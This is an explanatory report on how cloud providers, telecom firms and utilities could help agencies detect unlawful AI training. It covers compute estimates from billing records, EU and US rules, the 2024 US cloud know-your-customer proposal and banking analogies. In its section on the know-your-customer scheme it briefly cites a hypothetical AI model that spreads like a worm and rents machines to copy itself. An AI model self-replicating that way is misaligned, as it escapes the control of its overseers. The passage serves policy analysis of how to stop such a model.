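# Monitoring by security agencies and by cloud and telecommunications companies for unlawful AI development

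## What cloud and telecom companies can see, and which AI development is against the law

Monitoring for unlawful AI development means searching private companies' records for people who train or run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in breach of the law. A police force, an intelligence service or a regulator with its own investigators may do the searching. They are usually looking for a developer who rents processing power, or compute, from a cloud provider, which owns data centres and leases out the machines inside them. A telecom company carries the traffic between the developer and the cloud provider. Both companies know a good deal about the developer because they have to send bills and keep equipment running.

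Agencies already get information from both telecom and cloud companies. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point to laws that make telecom companies retain records of their customers' activities and laws that make cloud providers report child sexual abuse material. They propose that AI rules rely on cloud providers much as anti-money-laundering rules rely on banks.

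### Why developers rent their chips

An AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The chips process a batch of data, calculate the error in the model's output, adjust each weight slightly to reduce it, and repeat with the next batch. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and developers measure a run's size by the total number of these floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP a second at full speed. A single H100 would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, the size at which EU law begins to impose extra duties.

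Developers therefore divide the work among many chips, which need very fast links because they have to exchange their corrections after every batch. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the most advanced models were trained on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips, placed close together. Running a finished model for the public, called inference, also takes many chips, but developers can spread them out more easily.

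A cluster of that size requires a large upfront investment, and a company that operates many clusters can run each one more cheaply. Developers therefore often rent, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). This makes monitoring easier for an agency, because the companies able to rent out enough chips for a frontier model are far fewer than the banks that already check their customers' identities, and each serves several AI developers.

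### Who sees what

The table lists the information each company holds in the ordinary course of business. The entries on cloud providers are based on work by Heim and colleagues, who interviewed providers in six sessions between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small providers.

| Company and record | What the record contains | What an agency could learn | What it would miss |
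|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, customer file | Name, billing address, card or bank details, network addresses, times of access | Who pays, and from where someone logs in | The real customer, if the details are false |
| Cloud provider, bill | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer can have used | Whether it went into one large run or many small jobs |
| Cloud provider, telemetry (automatic readings from the hardware) | Power draw and traffic between machines; at some providers also how busy each chip and its memory are | Whether the pattern resembles training | The purpose of the model; a customer can also disguise the pattern, at some cost in speed |
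| Telecom company | Addresses at both ends, volume and timing of traffic | That a customer uses a certain data centre, and how much data moves | Traffic between chips inside the building, and anything under encryption |
| Electricity supplier | Power drawn by a site over time | That a large, steady load exists | Which tenant causes it, and with what task |

The entry on billing hardly depends on the small sample of six interviews, because a company that rents out machines by the hour has to know how many it rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues judge that a customer would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify this record. The customer file is much less reliable, since a determined person can invent most of what goes into it. For the few customers who ask for frontier-sized clusters, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance, where a bank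 may commission an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns a risky client.

The table does not include content, meaning the customer's own code, data and models. Providers typically cannot keep or inspect content, by design, so ordinary records do not show what a model is for or what data went into it. With further development, confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while chips process it, might let a customer prove such facts without handing over the data.

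Telecom companies are the least useful for detecting training. The heavy traffic passes between chips inside the building, and Heim and colleagues expect little exchange with outside networks during a frontier training run. Delivering the training data may not stand out either, since a line of 10 gigabits a second can carry 60 terabytes of text in about 13 hours. Telecom records are more useful for identifying people. If someone opened a cloud account under a false name, the IP address they log in from and the subscriber it belongs to may reveal their real name.

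The electricity supplier meters a whole site. Ten thousand H100s, at their rated 700 watts each, draw 7 megawatts before any cooling. A supplier could hardly miss such a load but could easily mistake its purpose, because climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling also produce heavy computing loads, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Smaller runs are barely noticeable. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day by Ansari's figures, an average of 150 kilowatts, while the EU requires energy reporting only from data centres of at least 500 kilowatts. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose both their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

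### The roles of the cloud provider

Heim and colleagues assign cloud providers four roles. As securers, they protect a developer's model and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information on who used which machines. As verifiers, they check who the customer is and compare the use the customer declared with how the machines were actually used. For example, if a developer claims to have trained several small models, its usage should be consistent with that. As enforcers, they deny a customer access to machines, permanently or until the customer shows that it has notified the government.

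Some of these roles are much harder than others. Providers already keep the records. Telling a large training run from other work is "likely feasible" in the authors' view, and measuring its compute is feasible. Providers cannot check which data or model a customer used without looking at content.

Heim and colleagues distinguish between keeping records and passing information to an agency. In many cases, they argue, providers should share records only in response to a warrant or another legal demand, though regulators might require them to report large training runs without being asked. They offer the scheme as a subject for debate rather than as a finished policy.

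Billing records also help only when a developer rents computing from an outside provider. Meta and Google train models in their own data centres, so no outside cloud provider has billing records of the work. In 2024 the most advanced research took place at companies of this kind or in close partnership with them, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its machines, but the developer would then be reporting on itself. Ansari rates billing records as usable for monitoring today, but gives as their two main limits that they miss developers with their own data centres and that nobody adds up one customer's use across several providers. To monitor a developer that has its own data centres, an agency has to rely on the electricity supplier, the company that sold the chips, and employees willing to talk.

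### Estimating a training run from the bill

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Chips in a training run never reach their full speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they achieve 35 per cent of it. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, and the total is

10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

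This amount of compute falls just short of the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider can work out the amount using only its billing records and an assumption about utilisation, without looking at what the customer ran.

The result depends on the assumed utilisation. At 40 per cent, the same rental comes to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the threshold. At 35 per cent, the customer would exceed it by renting the chips for four more days. The bill firmly establishes only an upper limit of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which the chips would reach only by running at full capacity for the whole month. Telemetry on how busy the chips were would narrow the range.

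A larger uncertainty is how the customer used the compute. Heim and colleagues call the product of cluster size and time a "compute budget", which a customer may use for one training run, several smaller ones or running a finished model. A budget above a legal threshold therefore shows only that a reportable run was possible. A budget well below the threshold rules out such a run, at least with that provider in that period.

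Fixed compute thresholds also become less accurate measures of a model's capability over time. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more developers each year. Other researchers have recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written by Leahy and Alfour for the campaign group ControlAI, gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent now costs about $73. A developer may therefore stay under a threshold and still train a model that would once have needed enough compute to exceed it.

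### What counts as unlawful in late 2026

Neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act prohibits training a model merely because it is large. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to general oversight. It required developers to report training runs above a set size. It also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, ten times the speed of the cluster in the example above. A 2024 Commerce Department proposal would have added identity checks on foreign cloud customers. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

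The federal measures that followed for US developers are voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes two of them: a scheme from June 2026 for government review of frontier models before release, and an accord of 29 September 2026 in which six technology companies promised internal controls and outside audits. A company that signed the accord would not break the law by skipping its audit. On the day of the accord, the president also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is why recent US rules use the term "SI" chips. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that this order puts no duties on private parties.

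That change of vocabulary is unrelated to the ban on superintelligence that some campaigners want. Leahy and Alfour define superintelligence as systems able to outsmart and outcompete humanity as a whole. They want an international prohibition, with mutual inspection, that would bind its members only once enough countries had joined. The prohibition is still only a proposal, so nobody can violate it yet.

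#### Duties to notify and register

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 52, the developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Training such a model is lawful, but failing to notify the Commission is a regulatory breach, for which Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty applies only if the model reaches the EU market, which a cloud company cannot tell from its billing records.

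New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers have to register from November. Until January, failing to register is almost the only way to break the law, and that too would be a regulatory matter, not a crime.

Cloud records could help with both laws, because neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. Ansari finds the same reliance on self-reporting in every compute rule he examines. A regulator with an estimate of compute from a cloud bill would at least know whom to ask.

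#### Export controls

Criminal law applies to AI development mainly through US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and a rule of October 2023 extended the restriction to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not buy the chips but appeared free to rent time on them abroad, and data centres opened in Malaysia, Singapore and nearby countries to serve them.

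Official advice supported that reading. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had advised that a company supplying computing capacity is not exporting, because it ships nothing to the user. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. In guidance that month, it warned that chip suppliers might still need a licence if they knew that a cloud provider would train models for a Chinese company's weapons or military-intelligence work. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

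The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and with it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the export category for model weights.

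"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power. TechCrunch equates that to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA. The threshold is low, since 750 H100s at 35 per cent utilisation would need more than fourteen months to perform 10^25 FLOP. It also applies to capacity rather than total operations, so a cloud provider can tell from the rental contract whether a customer exceeds it, without estimating utilisation.

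It is hard to know who the customer is. Under the new rule, a chip exporter must obtain records of the foreign data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including whether its clients have Chinese or other covered owners. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that a data centre's failure to supply these records is a red flag the exporter must resolve before shipping. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule more strictly, saying the failure creates a presumption that the exporter knows of a violation. It adds that the duty extends to customers' customers, because a permissible client might train or supply models for a Chinese company. The rule also exempts compute for "commercial recommender systems", such as the tools that rank products in an online shop. Billing records don't contain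 the workload details needed to tell whether a rented cluster is running such a system or training a chatbot.

The licence duty applies to whoever possesses the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them, and a switch to serving covered customers counts as a new transfer. A cloud provider that discovers it has such a customer may therefore have committed an offence itself, whereas under the EU's notification duty it would be reporting someone else.

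It is unclear how much of the rule will survive in court. BIS had pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it express power over remote use of controlled chips, and WilmerHale infers that the bureau thought it lacked that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, and the bill lapses if the Senate does not act before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. BIS also maintains that the 2023 wording already covered rentals, which would make some past deals unlawful. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier deals contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the bureau's own advice that computing capacity was not an export.

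A breach of export controls can be a civil or a criminal matter. The Export Control Reform Act reserves criminal punishment for wilful violations, so a data centre that overlooked a Chinese parent company would face a civil penalty at most, while one that helped to hide the parent could face prosecution. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports an August 2026 bill to extend the time limit for bringing both civil and criminal cases from five years to ten, because smuggling schemes often take more than five years to uncover. Some conduct, such as stealing a model's weights or renting chips with a stolen card, is criminal without any special law on AI.

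#### Breaches of contract

Much else that companies describe as misuse breaks only a contract. A cloud provider's terms of service may forbid activities that no statute mentions, and a developer that trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model, known as distillation, may break the rival's terms. Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A buyer that exceeds this private limit may lose its supply of chips. Whether it has also broken the law depends on the export rule, which is based on how much computing power the Chinese customers receive, not on their share of the buyer's chips.

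## The 2024 US proposal that cloud providers identify customers and report AI training

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell the government when one of them trained a powerful AI model. The department does not seem to have put the rule into force, but the proposal specifies what information a provider would have to request, store and hand over, and the comments on it show where such a scheme is likely to fail.

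### From hackers to AI developers

The proposal began with Executive Order 13984, issued on 19 January 2021, in the final days of the first Trump administration, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers for espionage and theft, then moved to new servers before investigators could obtain any records. Some rented through foreign resellers, which buy computing from a US company and sublet it, and may not keep track of who their customers are. The order directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US providers to check the identity of foreign customers.

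The department asked for advice in September 2021 and received 21 comments. According to the comments, providers had no uniform practice for identifying customers, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters already doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers.

Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 added AI to the scheme. It directed the department to require a report whenever a foreign person rented US computing to train a large AI model that might be useful for cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers.

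### A know-your-customer scheme for compute

In the same month, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar idea in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* to address a gap in export controls. Chinese companies could rent chips that they were barred from buying, and US providers had no duty to verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim argued that a blanket ban on these rentals would reduce US providers' market share and push China to build its own capacity. They preferred to let the rentals continue under monitoring, because a provider can end a rental at any time but an exported chip can't be recalled.

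Their scheme would apply to customers above a threshold of compute, measured in total operations, which providers can estimate from customers' bills. Providers would verify these customers' identities, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report those who match "high-risk" profiles specified by the government. The government could also require providers to deny service to entities of concern. Export rules could bar companies on the Entity List, a US register of foreign firms under special trade restrictions, from renting compute above the threshold.

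The threshold would need regular review, since training becomes more efficient. Providers would also have to cooperate to make evasion harder. Since providers compete with each other, Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what they may share under antitrust law. They left open whether the duties should cover companies that train models in their own data centres. One of their footnotes considers an AI model that spreads like a computer worm and rents more machines to copy itself. Checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity should stop such a model from renting machines.

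### What the proposed rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is much broader. It would apply to every US person that offers infrastructure as a service, including US resellers but not the foreign subsidiaries of US companies. Its definition of infrastructure as a service includes virtual servers, free trials and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers. A provider would have to verify the identity of a foreign student who rents one small server for a week as well as that of a company that rents 10,000 chips.

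#### Identifying the customer

Each provider would write a Customer Identification Program describing how it checks customers' identities. The provider would first determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. If the customer and its beneficial owners are all US persons, most of the duties would not apply.

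The proposal would require a provider to verify the identity of any foreign customer or beneficial owner before opening an account. The provider could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the person was. Its customer identification program would also have to state when it would refuse to open an account, restrict one during the checks, or close one if the checks failed.

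#### Keeping the records

The provider would collect:

- the name and address of the customer and its beneficial owners, and the place from which they will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access

The department did not propose making providers collect national identification numbers, because it thought this would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Providers would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

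Most of this information would stay with the provider. The department would get an annual certification describing the provider's methods, its number of customers, its tools for detecting large training runs, and the foreign accounts it had failed to verify. An investigator would still need a lead and a lawful request to see an ordinary customer's file. The proposal would have made such requests more useful, because the file would contain a verified name.

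#### Supervising foreign resellers

If a company in Singapore rented servers from a US provider and sublet them, the provider would have to ensure that the company ran an identification program of the same standard, and give the department a copy within ten days of a request. If there were evidence that the reseller had no working program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed these problems, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

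This would extend the checks abroad without the US government inspecting foreign companies. It would also make a commercial supplier responsible for policing its own customer, relying only on paperwork from that customer. The department admitted that it could not estimate how many foreign resellers exist, because only the providers know.

#### Reporting a training run

Under the scheme, only the AI report would send an individual customer's details to the government without a government request. A provider would have to file it within 15 days of the transaction or of learning of it. A foreign reseller would have to report to its US provider by the same deadline, and the provider would have to forward the report to the government within 30 days of the transaction.

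The report would contain the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the weights are protected and list any security incidents in the past four years that exposed a model's weights or source code.

A provider could fill in most of the first half from its own files, but would have to ask the customer about security practices and past thefts. Even so, the department expected a report to take 20 minutes on average.

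Failure to report could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. These penalties were for breaching the reporting and identification duties. The proposal did not forbid foreign customers from training large models, so a developer could be reported without having broken any law.

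### Judging what a model can do

The duty to report would depend on the provider's "knowledge" of a transaction that "results or could result" in the training of a model useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge includes awareness that such a transaction is highly probable. The government may also infer knowledge if a provider wilfully avoids the facts, so a provider could not protect itself by declining to ask.

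However, it would have had great difficulty knowing what to look for. The definition covers models whose capabilities could help with an attack and that either meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". Dual-use foundation models are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of adjustable numbers, and perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The capabilities listed as useful for an attack include finding software vulnerabilities, deceiving people into giving up access, choosing targets and producing disinformation.

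Cloud billing records don't show what kind of model a customer is training or what it could be used for. Two customers who each rent 10,000 chips for a month have the same billing record, even if one is training a weather model and the other a model that writes software. Inspecting the customer's files would only partly solve this problem, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. Even the developer may not know how good its model is at finding flaws until it has tested the finished model.

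The department proposed to deal with the problem later by publishing technical conditions in the Federal Register, possibly including an amount of compute. The definition would cover any model that met them. The 2023 order had set its own conditions, but the text of the proposed rule gives no numerical threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model. A provider could comply with such a rule by calculating the compute used in training, but it would also have to report the weather model.

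The words "could result" widen the duty further. Read literally, they might cover every foreign rental big enough for a large training run, including rentals by customers who only run models that are already trained.

None of the department's four worked examples covers the hardest case, an ordinary customer who rents machines, pays the bill and does not discuss the work. In one example, a foreign company signs an agreement for a model whose specifications the provider knows. In two others, a US company trains the model itself for a foreign client. In the fourth, a US investor pays partly in computing credits and has "reason to believe" that the recipient will train a covered model, but the department does not explain where that belief comes from.

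i2Coalition, the trade association for internet infrastructure companies, asked in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications about their models. That would make the duty manageable, but a developer with something to hide would sign a false one. A false certificate might still have some legal value, because the proposal also prohibited false statements made to the department "indirectly through any other person", though prosecuting a foreign company over one would be difficult.

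### How the rule departed from the academic design

| Question | Know-your-customer paper, October 2023 | Proposed rule, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity must the provider verify? | Customers above a compute threshold | All foreign customers, however little they rent |
| What leads to a report? | A match with a high-risk profile specified by the government | Knowledge that a foreign customer is training, or could be training, a model useful for cyberattacks |
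| How large must a run be? | A number of total operations, reviewed regularly | Left to later technical rules |
| When can the government cut off service? | When the customer is an entity of concern | When it finds a pattern of malicious cyber activity |
| Are companies that use their own data centres covered? | Possibly | No |

The differences come largely from the two executive orders. A rule against hackers has to cover small customers because a hacker may need only a few cheap servers, but a rule about AI training can exempt nearly everyone except AI developers, who need thousands of chips. The department put both in one text, which attached its AI reports to a very large identification scheme.

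The department could restrict the accounts of a foreign person, or of all foreign persons in a country, only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that they were using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The restriction would lapse after a year unless the department renewed it. On receiving an AI report, the department could ask further questions, recommend precautions to the provider, or review the transaction under its existing powers over technology supply chains. It had no express power to stop a training run merely because of its size, whereas Egan and Heim wanted the government to be able to withhold compute from particular customers.

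### False names and front companies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, agreed with the aim of keeping foreign attackers off US clouds but expected the rule to miss them. The people the government most wants to find are also the most likely to evade the rule, and ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* lists the ways to do so: stolen payment details, disguised identities, chains of shell companies, and verified accounts bought on the black market.

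This is a strong objection to the rule as a measure against hackers, because checking a customer's identity when an account is opened does not stop someone from taking over the account later. ITIF's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts and kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

Stolen cards and hijacked accounts are less useful for large training runs. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips for 30 days cost about $14 million. Few stolen cards could pay that, and the owner of a hijacked account would notice the bill. Someone who wants that much capacity will usually have to negotiate for it, which gives the provider time to investigate.

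Well-funded front companies would have remained a problem, partly because of how the proposal defined ownership and US persons. If five investors each held 20 per cent of a company, none would have met the ownership test, so the provider would have had to find out which of them, if any, controlled it. The proposal also counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, so a company registered in Delaware and owned on paper by a California resident would have escaped most of the rule unless the provider found out that the owner was acting for someone abroad.

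ITIF also argued that to apply the checks only to foreigners, a provider has to know who is foreign. Any foreigner can claim to be American, so in practice the provider would have to demand proof from everyone. ITIF cited a report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives that advises the US president, on the abuse of domestic infrastructure. NSTAC found no consistent method, technical or otherwise, of separating foreign from domestic abusers quickly and accurately at scale, especially in routine online sales. It recommended a broad strategy against abuse wherever the abuser is located, because no single measure would be enough.

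The proposal required "reasonable due diligence" on customers who claimed to be American but did not specify how much was enough. A compute threshold avoids most of this difficulty. If only a few hundred customers rent enough chips to matter, a provider can verify all of them without first sorting them by nationality.

### Cost and lost customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the bureau did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The lower figure assumes about 25 providers, and the upper figure assumes 1,837 companies, almost all of them telecom resellers that probably do not resell cloud services. The upper figure comes to roughly $93,000 per company, which would be a minor expense for the four large providers that dominate the market but a noticeable one for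 a small reseller.

ITIF doubted that checking customers' identities would be so simple. Few customers have electronic identity documents, so staff would have to check paper documents and business registrations remotely, in many languages. Most providers lack the staff to detect forgeries, and new customers would wait longer for their accounts.

The bureau's estimates leave out customers who would switch to non-US providers. According to ITIF, foreign companies do not want the US government to know why and how they use computing, and many would choose a non-US cloud to avoid the risk. European governments already distrusted American providers because the US CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that those providers store abroad. France's security label for cloud services in effect shut US companies out, and ITIF expected reports on AI training to give other countries a similar argument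 for excluding them.

Egan and Heim also took the risk seriously, and proposed exempting customers below the frontier of AI development and persuading other governments to adopt the same standard. In 2023 most cloud providers were American, so the United States had some room to act first. The proposed rule included neither safeguard, because it covered small customers and applied only to US providers.

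The department had also budgeted little for reviewing the reports. It assumed 500 notifications, each taking two officials ten hours at $102.30 an hour, and gave the total as $409,200. Those figures multiply to just over $1 million, but either sum is small for an office that would have to judge which foreign training runs were dangerous. ITIF asked which agency would have the staff and expertise to analyse the reports. US officials had cited banks' suspicious-activity reports as a model, but banks can see the activity they report on more directly than cloud providers can.

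### An industry consortium

Under the proposal, a provider could apply for an exemption from the identification duties by running a program to deter abuse. The provider would list warning signs, such as a suspicious identity document or unusual account activity, then watch for them and respond. The department would also consider whether the provider voluntarily helped law enforcement, and whether it took part in a consortium in which companies analysed data together using methods that protect privacy. The consortium would share tools and expertise with smaller providers.

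ITIF objected to making companies with good security apply for relief that the government could revoke at any time. It preferred a broad and reliable exemption for careful providers, with extra duties for those that failed to address abuse.

The Institute for Security and Technology, another US think tank, developed the consortium idea into an alternative in which government agencies would not be standing members. Companies could warn one another about an account without giving the government a permanent view of their customers, which would partly ease the fears of foreign clients. Sharing warnings would also help providers stop hackers, since a hacker expelled by one provider will probably try another, perhaps with the same card or from the same address.

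The consortium would be less effective against unlawful AI training than against hacking. A developer that pays its bills and attacks nobody shows none of the usual warning signs and stands out only for the size of its order. Members would have to agree to share commercially sensitive figures on their largest customers, and a developer could rent from a company outside the group. The department seems to have seen the consortium only as a tool against hacking, because an exempt provider would still have had to file AI reports.

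### Identity checks and surveillance

ITIF objected on privacy grounds that hackers could steal the scans of identity documents that providers would hold. The proposal allowed verification without documents, so a provider could reduce that risk, though customers might then find it easier to deceive the provider.

Asad Ramzanali, who writes on technology policy, argues that know-your-customer duties do not amount to surveillance of content. The list of required records supports this, since it includes no code, data or models, and a provider could collect everything on it while the customer's files stayed encrypted. The most intrusive item is the log of IP addresses with the date and time of each access. Two years of these entries can show when a person works and roughly where, which reveals a lot about an individual but much less about a company.

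The requirement to report AI training is harder to defend in these terms. ITIF maintained that providers do not collect specific information on how customers use their services, and should not. Egan and Heim wrote that providers already know how much compute each customer uses, so a scheme based on compute could work without reducing privacy. Both are right, because a provider knows how much compute a customer has used but not what for. The trigger in the proposed rule, however, depended on the purpose. A cautious provider facing criminal penalties for wilful blindness would have had a reason to question customers about their models or look inside their accounts. A court might then have treated the provider as an agent of the state. A trigger based only on compute would have removed that incentive to investigate customers.

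ITIF objected that developers could stay just below a compute threshold, and that the threshold's meaning would change as AI improved. Egan and Heim had proposed regular reviews and cooperation among providers to address both problems. The reviews are easier to arrange because a government can change the threshold by itself, while cooperation depends on competitors being willing to share what they know.

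### What became of the rule

When President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, he removed the instruction behind the AI reports and the foreign-reseller duties. The identity checks for providers' direct customers rested on a 2021 order from his first term. The proposal's formal list of legal authorities includes the 2021 order but not the 2023 one. In principle, the department could have dropped the AI reports and finished the rest.

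The Department of Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the proposed rule as of late 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a text collected in March 2025.

The export rule of November 2026 revives part of the proposal's purpose under different legislation. It applies according to who the customer is and how much computing power is offered, rather than what a model can do. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also counts linked data centres together. An operator therefore could not stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two connected sites.

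The new rule also gives chip suppliers much of the work. Even when a shipment needs no licence, they must warn the recipient that serving covered companies above the limit would require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand generally need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must report monthly.

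Because the duties attach to the chips, a customer gains less by leaving an American cloud for a foreign one that uses the same hardware, which partly addresses ITIF's concern about lost business. The burden falls on foreign operators. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that their existing contracts may not entitle them to ask who their customers' customers are. The rule is already in force, but the government is taking comments until 18 January 2027.

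The 2026 rule mainly targets data centres in third countries. The 2024 proposal would also have covered foreign developers renting chips in the United States, and would have required providers to verify their identities before giving them access.

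## What reporting by banks and electricity suppliers has achieved

The 2024 proposal has not taken effect, so nobody knows how well cloud providers would report AI training, and the nearest evidence comes from other industries. US banks have reported suspicious customers to the government for decades, and from about 2014 the electricity supplier in Sacramento, California, gave police lists of homes that might contain illegal cannabis farms. The banks and the utility searched ordinary business records for signs of crimes they could not observe directly, and a cloud provider would have to do the same.

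### How banks report their customers

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has extended several times, requires banks to keep records and report certain transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. About 335,000 filers, including banks and casinos, submit reports.

A bank first identifies the customer. It obtains a name, address, date of birth and identification number, and checks them against documents or databases. If the customer is a company, the bank usually also asks who owns or controls it. The bank then monitors the account and files two main kinds of report.

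A bank files a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, however innocent the reason. Some customers split their deposits to stay below this threshold, which is called structuring and is a crime even if the money was obtained legally.

Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) requires judgement. A bank must file one, normally within 30 days, if it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal proceeds, is meant to evade the reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. Software flags unusual payments. An employee then decides whether an innocent explanation is likely and, if not, writes an account of what happened. The bank must not tell the customer that it has filed a report.

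A duty to report every customer above a compute threshold would work like the cash report. The 2024 proposal was closer to the suspicious activity report, because providers would have had to judge whether a rental could produce a dangerous model.

### What investigators do with the reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the year to September 2025. Suspicious activity reports were up from 4.3 million three years earlier. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million. The three-month difference between the periods can hardly explain a gap of 700,000, so the two counts probably include different filings.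 Both counts average more than 11,000 suspicious activity reports a day.

Nobody publishes the share of these reports that helped to solve a crime. The best figures come from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. According to FinCEN, 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject who already appeared in at least one Bank Secrecy Act report. Only 11.7 per cent of their investigations began with a report. Investigators therefore mostly search the reports after something else has made them suspect a person.

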